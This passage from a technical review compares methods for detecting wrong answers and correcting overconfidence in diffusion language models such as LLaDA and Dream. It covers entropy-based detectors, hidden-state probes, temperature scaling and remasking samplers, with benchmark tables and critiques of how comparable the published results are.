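| AmbigQA | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Steering helped both models on all four datasets. LLaDA was level with Llama 3 or slightly ahead on three of them. It was clearly ahead only with ordinary sampling on CoQA and with steering on TruthfulQA. The standard deviations in these comparisons range from 0.02 to 0.11, so the results show little sign of a general advantage for either model. Raising the sampling temperature, a simpler way to get variety, gave LLaDA part of the gain from steering, with an AUROC of 0.89 on TruthfulQA and 0.83 on TriviaQA.

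The method's samples depend on earlier ones, so a computer can't generate them all in parallel, and it has to run the entailment model throughout generation. High semantic entropy can also mean that a question has several right answers, as when someone asks for one way to measure the expansion rate of the universe. The grading was lenient, since it relied on a modest overlap in wording with a reference answer.

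Park and Cho's results for LLaDA look inconsistent with those of Vazhentsev and colleagues, who found that semantic entropy barely worked for LLaDA-1.5 on TriviaQA, with a PRR of 0.11. The results probably differ because the two studies weighted the samples differently. Vazhentsev and colleagues add up sequence probabilities from the last denoising step, which are unreliable for diffusion models. Park and Cho use each group's share of the samples, corrected for steering. Kernel language entropy, which uses no token probabilities, had a PRR of 0.60 on the same questions in Vazhentsev and colleagues' experiments.

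Replacing the last-step probabilities with the Monte Carlo bound is a less reliable fix. It raised the mean PRR of semantic entropy from 0.19 to 0.27 for LLaDA-1.5 but lowered it from 0.26 to 0.15 for Dream, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. Counting answers seems safer than weighting them by a probability that the model can't compute exactly.

*OSCAR*, by Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues, compares parallel denoising runs token by token before they finish and flags positions where the entropy across runs exceeds a threshold. It aims to find unreliable tokens before the sampler commits them and builds the rest of the answer around them. The method measures uncertainty by disagreement between runs and uses the denoising steps to decide when to intervene.

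## Detectors trained to spot wrong answers

A detector can learn, from answers marked right or wrong, which patterns tend to accompany an error, whereas scores such as trajectory entropy apply the same formula to every answer. At least four such detectors for diffusion models appeared between September 2025 and August 2026. One of them, TDGNet by Weng and colleagues, models a run as a graph of tokens that changes over time. Among the other three, the reported AUROC rose with each new detector, from TraceDet to DynHD to DeMTS. Judging that progress requires knowing what kinds of errors diffusion models make and whether the published scores are comparable.

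### What the errors look like

In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) measured how often diffusion models hallucinate, or fluently state falsehoods. They paired LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, using base models to exclude the effects of post-training. The models answered short questions about Wikipedia facts, wrote long answers on Wikipedia topics, and responded to questions about things that don't exist.

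| Measure | LLaDA-8B | LLaMA-3-8B | Dream-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions: wrong, among those attempted | 95.1% | 85.9% | 92.5% | 89.1% |
| Short questions: right, among all | 3.9% | 10.3% | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| Long answers: precision | 0.271 | 0.408 | 0.345 | 0.376 |
| Long answers: recall | 0.306 | 0.293 | 0.400 | 0.441 |
| Invented things treated as real | 87.1% | 73.4% | 98.5% | 94.1% |

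Each diffusion model did worse than its autoregressive partner on every measure except LLaDA's recall. The gap between Dream and Qwen, the better-matched pair, is small. LLaDA's larger deficit may partly reflect its much smaller training set. Guo and Tan also had the diffusion models denoise blocks of 1,024 tokens, far longer than the models were trained to handle, and caution that error rates may differ in normal use.

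Of the diffusion models, only Dream benefited from extra denoising steps. On long answers, its combined score for precision and recall rose with each doubling of the number of steps from 128 to 1,024, while LLaDA's stayed near 0.27. Guo and Tan attribute this to LLaDA filling in text mostly from left to right, whereas Dream's sampler follows a less fixed order.

They also labelled 200 hallucinated outputs by hand and found three kinds of failure that they consider specific to diffusion:

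| Failure | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete denoising: fragments or empty symbols remain in the text | 60% | 44% |
| Context intrusion: the text jumps to an unrelated topic, such as a coding tutorial | 38% | 58% |
| Premature termination: the text breaks off abruptly | 18% | 13% |

An output can have more than one label. The percentages cover only visibly broken outputs, so they don't show how often diffusion models break down in this way. A reader can spot most of these failures without a detector, but a well-formed sentence that names the wrong person is harder to catch.

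### TraceDet: choosing the informative steps

*TraceDet* (Chang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways wrong answers develop during denoising. Some runs switch between the right answer and a wrong one. Others move from one wrong answer to another. When asked who plays the lead in the comedy series *Life's Too Short*, a model went from "Hugh Mack" to "Tom F." to "Tom Hardy", but the answer is Warwick Davis. A third group keeps the same wrong answer throughout. When asked for the US capital between 1785 and 1790, a model answered Philadelphia from the eighth step to the last. Changes between drafts can't reveal this third kind of error, though high entropy might.

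TraceDet's input is the entropy of every token at every denoising step. A small transformer network assigns each step $t$ a probability $p_t$ of being kept, and a classifier then predicts from the kept steps whether the answer is wrong. Nobody labels which steps matter, so the two parts learn together from the labels on the finished answers. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} + \beta\sum_t\left[p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{\tau} + (1-p_t)\ln\frac{1-p_t}{1-\tau}\right].$$

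The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second term is zero when every $p_t$ equals a target share $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.2$, keeping a step with certainty adds 1.61 to the sum and dropping it with certainty adds 0.22, so the network keeps a step only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the difference. Values of $\tau$ between 0.2 and 0.3 gave the best results.

Chang and colleagues tested the detector on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with 200 test questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CommonsenseQA. For the first two datasets, they used another language model, Qwen3-8B, to label wrong answers. Its labels matched human judgments 90% of the time on TriviaQA and 84% on HotpotQA. The detector's mean AUROC over the three datasets and two settings for the number of steps was 0.720 for LLaDA and 0.808 for Dream.

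Little of this gain comes from selecting steps, the idea behind the method. A plain average of the entropies had a mean AUROC of 0.628 for LLaDA and 0.653 for Dream. The method's network reached 0.691 and 0.784 when trained on all the steps. Selecting steps added less than 0.03 for either model, although it helped in 11 of the 12 settings.

### DynHD: comparing a run with an expected path

*DynHD* (Qian, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that TraceDet has two weaknesses. First, it includes the end-of-text markers that fill the unused part of a response. If the answer takes five tokens out of 128, the entropies of the other 123 can obscure the signal. Second, TraceDet keeps isolated steps and may lose the overall trend. In correct answers, entropy tends to fall smoothly towards zero, while in wrong ones it often stalls or rises again near the end.

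DynHD works as follows:

1. At each step, it discards the padding and reduces the remaining entropies to three numbers: their mean, their maximum, and the mean of the $k$ highest.
2. A generator network, trained only on correct answers, predicts from the question how these three numbers should develop.
3. A second network receives the actual numbers, the predicted ones and the change from step to step, and estimates the chance that the answer is wrong. Additional loss terms teach it to treat departures from the predicted path and late rises in entropy as signs of error.

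Qian and colleagues used 1,400 questions for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing, with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The mean AUROC was 0.842 for LLaDA and 0.843 for Dream.

Modelling change over time contributes most. Flattening the steps together instead lowered the mean by about 0.19 for LLaDA and 0.20 for Dream. Leaving the padding in lowered it by about 0.09 and 0.11. Giving all steps equal weight lowered it by about 0.02, and removing either of the extra loss terms lowered it by about 0.01. No published test removes only the predicted path, so its contribution is unknown.

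### DeMTS: keeping tokens and steps together

*DeMTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that TraceDet and DynHD both compress the data too soon. TraceDet discards steps, and DynHD reduces all the tokens at a step to three numbers. Both methods can hide relations between tokens. For example, in some wrong answers a few tokens become certain while the rest stay uncertain to the end, and in other wrong answers one unstable token disturbs the tokens that depend on it.

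DeMTS therefore treats the run as a multivariate time series, a set of quantities that change together over time. It learns to sort tokens with similar roles into a fixed number of groups, using their entropy, their position and the diffusion model's internal representation of them. These groups serve as the variables because token positions aren't comparable across answers; the tenth token may be a name in one answer and a comma in another. The detector then models how each group changes over time and how the groups affect one another, giving more weight to these interactions late in the run.

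Before grouping, it rescales each token's entropy $H_{i,t}$ by the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at that step:

$$\hat H_{i,t} = \frac{H_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Rescaling makes it clear that an entropy of 0.5 is low early on, when the average might be 2, but very high near the end, when the average might be 0.05.

DeMTS had a mean AUROC of 0.873 for LLaDA and 0.874 for Dream, about 0.03 above DynHD. When Zhang and colleagues removed any one of six components, the mean for LLaDA fell below DynHD's 0.842. Their main ablation doesn't remove the internal representations alone, so some of the improvement may come from this richer input, which neither TraceDet nor DynHD takes from the denoising steps, rather than from the time-series model.

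### Whether the published scores are comparable

The scores of 0.720, 0.842 and 0.873 are not directly comparable, so part of each apparent improvement may come from easier questions, cleaner labels or more training data. In the DynHD paper, the scores for TraceDet and all the other competing methods are identical to those Chang and colleagues had published. The two papers used different judges and different numbers of test questions, so fresh runs would not have matched so exactly. Qian and colleagues probably took the numbers from the earlier paper. The DeMTS paper repeats the same TraceDet scores, and its scores for DynHD are within 0.002 of the originals. Weng and colleagues also use these TraceDet scores as the benchmark for their untrained score TRE, although they graded the answers differently.

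Vazhentsev and colleagues provide an independent check, since they ran TraceDet and DynHD on the same eight datasets. They also tested four trained detectors from research on autoregressive models. SAPLMA is a classifier on hidden states, and SATRMD measures how unusual the hidden states are compared with those in the training data. TAD and LookBackLens learn from attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. The table shows mean prediction rejection ratios (PRR):

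| Score | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | ReFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceDet | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| DynHD | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| SAPLMA | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| TAD | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| LookBackLens | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| SATRMD | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Commitment confidence, untrained | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

DynHD's large lead over TraceDet disappeared. On TriviaQA, one of the datasets in the original papers, TraceDet had the higher PRR on all three models (0.42 against 0.30, 0.68 against 0.51, and 0.64 against 0.59). These results don't refute the published AUROCs, because the metric, the samplers and two of the three models differ from those in the original papers, but they show that DynHD's advantage depends on the setup.

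Neither diffusion-specific detector clearly beat commitment confidence, and on LLaDA-1.5 both did worse. None of the three detector papers uses commitment confidence as a baseline, so they don't show whether a trained detector improves on it.

The detectors designed for autoregressive models transferred well to diffusion models. SAPLMA and TAD beat both diffusion-specific detectors on LLaDA-1.5 and ReFusion. Vazhentsev and colleagues conclude that raw internal states work on diffusion models, while hand-designed features from autoregressive research fit them poorly. The results for LLaDA-1.5 support this, but LookBackLens, which relies on such features, did best of the trained detectors on both Dream and ReFusion. SAPLMA did well on average but failed on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, where its PRR was at most 0.04 on every model.

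### When the hidden states predict success

A probe on hidden states can also make predictions before the answer is finished. Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, recorded the hidden states of LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B at seven points in runs of 128 steps. At each point and layer, they trained a logistic regression to predict whether the final output would work: whether a JSON data file would match its specification, a program would pass its tests, or an answer would be correct. They also trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. The table gives AUROCs:

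| Task | LLaDA, first step | LLaDA, best step | Dream, first step | Dream, best step | Qwen, before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON files | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Programs (MBPP) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The prediction is well above chance at the first step, when the whole response is still masked. This early signal mostly reflects the difficulty of the question. Qwen's hidden states predicted the diffusion models' success almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.76. On the JSON task, Chiu and Liu also scored five runs per question after the second pass and completed only the most promising one, but this didn't raise the success rate.

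Denoising then added 0.08 to 0.11 on the three tasks other than JSON. Chiu and Liu describe this gain as unique to diffusion models, but their experiment doesn't show that, because they probed Qwen only before it wrote its first token. An autoregressive model also has new hidden states after each token it writes. In Cacioli's study of Gemma 3 4B, the best probe used the last token of the answer. Probing Qwen's finished answers would provide the missing comparison.

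The signal is strongest in different layers in the two models. In LLaDA, which has 33 layers including the input, it peaked in layers 22 to 28 on three of the four tasks. Dream's best layers were mostly in the middle and upper part of the network, as in Qwen, the model Dream is derived from. On the JSON task, however, Dream's best layers moved down to layers 4 to 7 from the 32nd step onwards.

The probe also beat scores computed from the token distributions at the same steps, by about 0.10 on average. Hidden states therefore contain useful information that the entropies at a single step don't. Chiu and Liu didn't test entropies over the whole run or commitment confidence. When they matched right and wrong answers for length, the AUROC fell by at most 0.09, so answer length explains only part of the result.

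Such a probe could save computation by stopping runs that are likely to fail. In a simulation, Chiu and Liu stopped a run once the probe gave failure a probability above 80%, and they report avoiding 36% to 98% of wasted computation. These percentages seem to describe how early the probe stopped the runs it rejected. They can't refer to all computation, because saving 98% of all steps would mean stopping nearly every run. LLaDA succeeded on 48.5% of the JSON tasks, so predicting failure for nearly every run would be right only about half the time, whereas the probe was right 73.5% of the time.

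The paper also doesn't report how many correct answers the system threw away, which a user would need to know. On ARC-Challenge, the probe's predictions were right 79.6% of the time for LLaDA, barely more than the 78.2% from always predicting success. The simulation doesn't count the computation needed to run the probe.

### Diffusion and autoregressive models on the same questions

The papers on TraceDet, DynHD and DeMTS contain no results for autoregressive models. Their baselines are methods from autoregressive research applied to LLaDA and Dream, and some are poorly suited to these models. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.44 for LLaDA on CommonsenseQA, which is worse than guessing. On TriviaQA its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.69, well below the 0.81 that Park and Cho measured for LLaDA. A detector that beats these baselines is better suited to diffusion models than they are, but its higher score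 doesn't show that errors are easier to detect in diffusion models than in autoregressive ones.

Results from other studies allow only a rough comparison with autoregressive models. On TriviaQA, DeMTS had an AUROC of about 0.89 for LLaDA, and DynHD had about 0.86. Li and colleagues measured 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B using its token probabilities, without training a detector, although Yadav and colleagues found only 0.68. If the higher figure is right, a trained detector spots LLaDA's wrong answers about as well as token probabilities alone spot Qwen's.

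Two studies trained probes for both kinds of model on the same questions. Chiu and Liu's probe, applied before the model wrote any text, predicted success better for Qwen than for the diffusion models on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, but worse on the other two tasks. On GSM8K problems with typos, the correctness probe in *Unsure but Certain* ranked answers more accurately for LLaMA-3 than for LLaDA. Neither study gives evidence that wrong answers are generally easier to detect in diffusion models.

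### Transfer to new tasks

A detector is most useful on questions for which nobody has labelled answers. Qian and colleagues tested this by training on one dataset and testing on another, and Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with DeMTS:

| Trained on | Tested on | TraceDet | DynHD | DeMTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 0.731 | 0.854 | 0.822 |
| TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | 0.615 | 0.686 | 0.702 |
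| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 0.574 | 0.733 | 0.741 |
| HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA | 0.650 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA | 0.748 | 0.736 | 0.748 |
| CommonsenseQA | HotpotQA | 0.662 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| Mean | | 0.663 | 0.729 | 0.735 |

When the detectors are tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, mean AUROC falls by about 0.11 for DynHD and 0.14 for DeMTS, and DeMTS's lead over DynHD nearly disappears. DynHD works well on HotpotQA after training on TriviaQA, which also has short factual answers, but much less well on TriviaQA after training on HotpotQA.

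The untrained TRE scored above all three of these means on the same datasets. The comparison is inexact because the judges and test questions differed, but an untrained score looks like the safer choice for a new task. The transfer tests cover only questions with short answers. None of the three papers takes a detector trained on trivia and tests it on mathematics, code or summaries, or moves a detector from one diffusion model to another. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that DynHD may have particular trouble with unfamiliar subjects, because its generator learns the expected path from correct answers in the same domain.

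## Correcting overconfidence

There are two ways to correct an overconfident diffusion model. One is to rescale its confidence score after it answers, as with any other model. The other is to change how the sampler uses confidence during generation, which, unlike rescaling, can change the answer. Rescaling takes little compute and removes most of the calibration error on questions like those used to fit it. Changing the sampler has less consistent effects, and part of the reported gain comes from weak baselines.

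### Rescaling the finished score

Li and colleagues fitted a temperature on 30% of each test set, about 400 problems for GSM8K, and measured ECE on the rest. They also tried a variant, difficulty-aware temperature scaling, because LLaDA's ECE grows with problem difficulty. The difficulty of a new problem isn't known in advance, so the variant uses raw confidence as a stand-in. It sorts the answers in the 30% used for fitting by confidence, divides them into five equal groups and fits a separate temperature to each.

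| Task | Model | ECE before | One temperature | Difficulty-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LLaDA-8B | 0.310 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.117 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| GSM-Hard | LLaDA-8B | 0.676 | 0.332 | – |
| MATH-500 | LLaDA-8B | 0.737 | 0.425 | – |
| TriviaQA | LLaDA-8B | 0.560 | 0.389 | – |

For LLaDA on GSM8K, the five temperatures ranged from 10 for the least confident group to about 2.45 for the most confident groups. They lower a raw confidence of 0.95 to 0.57 and one of 0.99 to 0.87, widening the gap from 0.04 to 0.30. Grouping the problems by their actual number of arithmetic operations gave almost the same result as grouping them by confidence.

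After rescaling, LLaDA is about as well calibrated on GSM8K as Qwen was before rescaling. But rescaling also improves Qwen, which ends up with about a fifth of LLaDA's calibration error. A fair comparison between the two kinds of model must therefore rescale both or neither.

The Brier score is more favourable to LLaDA. Giving every answer the model's average accuracy as its confidence would yield a Brier score of 0.233 for LLaDA and 0.161 for Qwen. Both models' raw scores were worse, at 0.299 and 0.172, but temperature scaling lowered them to 0.212 and 0.158. LLaDA's rescaled confidence improves on the constant baseline by 0.021 and Qwen's by only 0.003, which fits LLaDA's better ranking of answers by confidence on this task.

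Large calibration errors remain on the harder sets partly because temperature scaling can't lower a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, a limit that also applies to the corrupted prompts in *Unsure but Certain*. LLaDA solves only 15.6% of MATH-500, so even an infinite temperature, which would set every confidence to 0.5, would leave a calibration error of 0.34.

On TriviaQA, however, where accuracy is 43.4%, an infinite temperature would leave an error of 0.07, below the reported 0.389. The reported error is probably this high because the temperature was capped. One of the five GSM8K temperatures is exactly 10, which looks like the edge of a search range, and LLaDA's trivia confidences are so close to 1 that dividing their log-odds by 10 would still leave them high. When Li and colleagues fitted and tested on the full sets, the difficulty-aware variant also had exactly the same error as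 a single temperature on all three harder tasks, as it would if every group had reached the cap. A wider search, or a second parameter that shifts the log-odds, would probably have calibrated the trivia scores much better, but would not have improved their weak ranking.

More flexible methods avoid the floor at 0.5. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can map a raw confidence of 0.95 to 0.2 if answers with that confidence are right 20% of the time. On GSM8K it reduced ECE to almost zero for both models, as did histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. These results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on new questions. Li and colleagues don't mention a held-out set for them, and the AUROC they list for Qwen before the correction is 0.611, which is the value for all 1,319 problems, while the value for the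 test portion is 0.622. A step function evaluated on the data it was fitted to has almost no calibration error by construction.

Rescaling also depends on the new questions resembling the old ones. Li and colleagues split GSM8K into easier and harder problems, fitted the correction on one half and applied it to the other:

| Fitted on | Applied to | Model | ECE before | One temperature | Difficulty-aware |
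|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | LLaDA-8B | 0.374 | 0.175 | 0.135 |
| Hard | Easy | LLaDA-8B | 0.256 | 0.180 | 0.158 |
| Easy | Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.187 | 0.140 | 0.141 |
| Hard | Easy | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.055 | 0.122 | 0.138 |

LLaDA is so overconfident that a temperature fitted on either the easy or the hard half of the problems improves its calibration on the other half. Qwen was already well calibrated on the easy problems, and a temperature fitted on the hard ones more than doubled its error there, presumably by making it underconfident. A temperature fitted on GSM8K did lower Qwen's ECE on two other sets of word problems, from 0.102 to 0.029 on SVAMP and from 0.419 to 0.316 on GSM-Hard. Li and colleagues don't report this test for LLaDA.

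Unlike a single temperature, a separate temperature for each group can reorder answers near the boundaries between groups. The reordering hardly affected LLaDA with five groups, but it lowered Qwen's AUROC by an average of 0.016 over five random splits.

### When confidence sets the order of writing

Rescaling a finished answer's score cannot undo bad guesses that the sampler committed early. A temperature inside the sampler would not solve this either. If the top probability at every position passes through the same increasing function, their ranking stays the same, so the sampler commits tokens in the same order and only the number of tokens above a threshold changes. Yuan and colleagues point out that one can measure a diffusion model's calibration separately by noise level, token type and decoding step, which would show where its confidence is unreliable.

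In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) tested whether confidence leads to a sensible order in column addition, where the right order is known because carries move left from the units. In 24,637 + 35,365, the digits in each of the three middle columns add up to 9, so each column passes on any carry it receives. The units, 7 + 5, produce a carry that passes through all three, making the leading digit of the sum 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. A model that relied only on the nearest columns would miss the carry and write 5.

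They gave the base version of LLaDA-8B sums of two 32-digit numbers, with four worked examples in the prompt. The sampler committed one digit per step, in one of three orders. The table shows the share of sums with every digit right, by the length of the chain of columns that add up to 9:

| Order | Ordinary sums | Chain of 4 | Chain of 8 | Chain of 20 | Chain of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence first | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
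| Units first | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 95.0% | 87.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% | 48.5% |

The same LLaDA network solved all 200 sums with a chain of 28 when it started from the units, but failed on 17 when it filled in the digits in confidence order. In 15 of the 17, the digit just above the chain was wrong. LLaDA gave these wrong digits an average probability of 0.96, and on average about half of the chain was still masked when the sampler committed them. Long chains are rare in ordinary sums, so an average over a normal test set would hardly reveal the problem.

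Better calibration alone might not prevent such errors. LLaDA got the digit above the chain right in at least 183 of the 200 sums, so even a probability near 1 would be less than 9 percentage points too high on average. Even a well-calibrated probability only describes a guess in its present context and doesn't measure how much the guess would improve if the sampler waited.

LLaDA's hidden states do contain some of that information. Kim and No trained a linear probe to recognise digits whose incoming carry could already be worked out from the neighbouring column. When the probe chose which position to fill next, LLaDA solved 179 of 180 sums, up from 165. The same kind of probe made one of their small addition models slightly worse, so it doesn't help every model.

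Confidence order was still far better than random order, and people can choose units-first order only because they know how addition works. On difficult 9×9 Sudoku puzzles, a small diffusion model filled 62.9% of the blank cells correctly in confidence order, compared with about 58% in two orders taken from a Sudoku solver. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) also reports that when a prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning, autoregressive models lose much of their accuracy, but masked diffusion models keep theirs. This is because the diffusion sampler tends to leave the uncertain answer tokens until the reasoning is in place.

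Training a model to suit confidence order can reinforce harmful behavior as well as useful behavior. Kim and No compared ordinary random masking with PUMA and PAPL, two published methods that focus training on the predictions a confidence-based sampler is likely to make. On sums with chains of 28 or more, a small model's error rate in confidence order was 0.8% after ordinary training, 9.2% with PUMA and 97.4% with PAPL. On Sudoku, PUMA raised accuracy from 62.9% to 75.3%.

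### Remasking doubtful tokens

A sampler that commits a token too early could remask it later. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares three remasking methods, WINO, Saber and COVER, with a sampler that commits every token above a confidence threshold and never revises it. The comparison used LLaDA and Dream on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming tasks.

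WINO approximates leave-one-out confidence for every committed token in the same pass that makes its usual predictions. It adds an extra mask at each position in the current block, and this mask can't attend directly to the token already there. If a token's probability at its extra mask is below 0.8, WINO remasks the token.

With blocks of 32 tokens, the usual setting, WINO raised the best accuracy by an average of about 0.4 points for LLaDA and 0.5 for Dream. These gains are within the margin of error, and each step took longer. With blocks of 128, the gains were about 1.3 and 1.5 points, but accuracy remained below that of the plain threshold with blocks of 32. Saber and COVER did no better overall.

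Remasking seldom changes anything. About 75% to 95% of the tokens that WINO remasked came back the same, at nearly equal rates in right and wrong answers. Frković and colleagues also tried computing the true leave-one-out confidences on a programming set, which took about 14 times as many passes and did not improve accuracy. Remasking a doubtful token's neighbours as well didn't help either. They conclude that the bottleneck is the model's inability to predict a better token, and that effective revision may need different training.

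Revision helped Kim and No's small models much more with sums than with mazes. Repeatedly masking each digit of a finished sum and replacing the least likely one raised the PUMA-trained model's accuracy from 90.1% to 99.9%, because the remaining digits determine the missing one. In mazes, where the model marks the cells on the route, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.5%. Wrong cells come in connected groups, so the neighbours of a masked cell support the same mistake.

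### DecoCal: combining predictions from several steps

*DecoCal* (Xu, Zhang and Wan, 2026) aims to prevent early mistakes by requiring a prediction to stay stable over time. On a GSM8K problem about a writer's working hours, LLaDA-1.5 with a plain threshold committed the final answer, 96, at steps 42 and 43 of 89, before it had written out the calculation. It later filled in "20 + 28 + 56 = 96", although the sum is 104. With DecoCal, it wrote most of the reasoning first and gave 104.

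For every position, DecoCal keeps a running distribution $q$ beside the network's current distribution $p$. Each step goes as follows:

1. The network computes $p_t$ from the partial text.
2. DecoCal updates the running distribution, $q_t \propto q_{t-1}^{\,1-w_t}\, p_t^{\,w_t}$, with the weight $w_t = \sigma\bigl(2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_{t-1})\bigr)$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart.
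3. It remasks a committed token if $q_t$ gives that token a higher probability than $p_t$ does, meaning that support for it has dropped. By default this can happen once per position.
4. It commits a token at a masked position if the token's probability under $q_t$ is at least 0.9 and it is also the most likely token under $p_t$. On most tasks a remasked position has to wait eight steps first.
5. If no position qualifies, it commits the one with the highest current probability, so that the process never stalls.

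Suppose the running distribution gives a token 0.6 and the only other candidate 0.4, and the network now gives the token 0.95. The weight is 0.66, and the running probability rises to 0.89, short of the 0.9 threshold. If the network gives 0.95 again at the next step, the running probability reaches 0.93 and DecoCal commits the token. A plain threshold of 0.9 would have committed it one step earlier.

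The delay is short because $w_t$ is never below one half, so the current prediction always counts at least as much as the whole history. Its weight increases the further it departs from that history, so a sudden burst of overconfidence gets a large weight, even though the method is meant to dampen such bursts. Still, replacing the formula with a fixed weight of 0.5 lowered LLaDA-1.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 63.0% to 61.8%. Removing remasking lowered it to 58.2%, and removing the running distribution lowered it to 57.5%.

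DecoCal raised accuracy on GSM8K from 59.0% to 63.0% for LLaDA-1.5 and from 36.0% to 60.1% for Dream, but both baselines are low. Xu and colleagues had LLaDA-1.5 denoise all 256 tokens as one block, and confidence-based samplers are known to perform badly in that setting. With blocks of 64, on 200 of the problems, the ordinary sampler reached 79.5% and DecoCal 81.5%. Block length mattered far more than the method, as Frković and colleagues also found for remasking. A sliding window similarly lets Dream solve 76% of GSM8K with a plain threshold.

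The evidence that DecoCal improves calibration is thin. On 200 GSM8K problems, it reduced ECE from 0.548 to 0.328 when an answer's score was the mean probability of its tokens, and from 0.382 to 0.216 when the score was the last token's probability, but raised it from 0.165 to 0.252 when the score was the least certain token's probability. The ordinary sampler's 0.548 is puzzling because the mean lies between the lowest and highest token probabilities, yet its ECE exceeds those of both (0.165 and 0.340). That could happen only if the mean was far too high for some answers and far too low for others. DecoCal also uses no labelled answers, so nothing ensures that its running probabilities match how often answers are correct.

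### BAYESER: averaging over nearby weights

*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* looks for instability in another place. A trained network is one set of weights among many that would fit the data about equally well. If small changes to the weights would change a prediction, the sampler has reason to wait. The method, BAYESER, has a preparatory stage and a writing stage:

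1. It attaches small adjustable matrices to the last one to four layers of the released model. These start with no effect, so the central version is the released model itself.
2. It uses training problems to estimate how strongly the model's predictions react to changes in these matrices. This defines a bell-shaped distribution around the released weights, narrow in directions where predictions are sensitive and wide where they aren't. A setting called the prior precision controls the overall width.
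3. It draws ten sets of weights from this distribution.
4. At each denoising step, it computes the predictions of all ten versions and averages their probabilities at every mask.
5. It counts the positions whose highest averaged probability passes a threshold of 0.85 or 0.9. It then commits that number of positions, or one if none passes, choosing those with the lowest entropy.

Suppose the released model gives its best guess a probability of 0.95 at two positions. At the first, all ten versions of the model stay near 0.95. At the second, five give 0.95 and five give 0.45, so the average is 0.70. The two positions have the same ordinary confidence, but BAYESER commits the token at the first and leaves the second for later. The answer's overall confidence is the geometric mean of the averaged probabilities its tokens had when they were committed.

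The table gives accuracy and ECE for Dream-7B. "Plain entropy" orders positions by entropy without sampling weights. MBPP and HumanEval are programming tasks. The BAYESER column uses the settings the paper lists for best calibration.

| Task | Confidence threshold | Plain entropy | BAYESER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 57.6%, 0.292 | 57.0%, 0.290 | 56.7%, 0.163 |
| HumanEval | 54.9%, 0.309 | 57.3%, 0.273 | 55.1%, 0.202 |
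| GSM8K | 76.2%, 0.100 | 78.2%, 0.071 | 76.9%, 0.065 |
| MATH-500 | 42.4%, 0.455 | 40.0%, 0.463 | 43.5%, 0.427 |
| Sudoku (4×4) | 97.6%, 0.031 | 97.6%, 0.030 | 97.4%, 0.030 |
| Countdown | 18.9%, 0.665 | 23.9%, 0.601 | 27.8%, 0.257 |

The sampled weights made a clear difference to ECE on the programming tasks and on Countdown. On MBPP, ECE fell by 0.129 while accuracy dropped by 0.9 points. On GSM8K, plain entropy ordering achieved about four fifths of the ECE improvement, with higher accuracy and a better Brier score. On Sudoku, ECE had little room to improve, and the settings for best accuracy raised it to 0.040. On Countdown, those settings reached 32.1% accuracy, but a competing sampler that looks ahead along several candidate paths reached 41.5%, with an ECE of 0.456.

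The choice of settings probably makes these results look too good. For most tasks, the paper lists separate settings for best accuracy and best calibration, chosen from sweeps over the number of layers, the prior precision and the threshold, and it describes no validation set for this. Performance can depend heavily on these settings. With four layers and a prior precision of 200, accuracy on 128 MBPP problems was 46% and ECE was about 0.05, but halving the prior precision reduced accuracy to zero. HumanEval is the fairest test because it reuses both the weight distribution and the settings from MBPP, and ECE still fell by about a third.

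The benefit largely disappeared on LLaDA. ECE fell from 0.476 to 0.436 on MBPP and from 0.691 to 0.628 on HumanEval, but changed by less than 0.01 on the other four tasks. Accuracy on Countdown fell from 35.1% to 28.8%.

BAYESER also takes longer than a plain threshold. Running HumanEval on Dream took 13.4 minutes with the threshold, 17 to 22 minutes with one sampled layer, and 29 to 53 minutes with four. Memory use rose by less than 10%.

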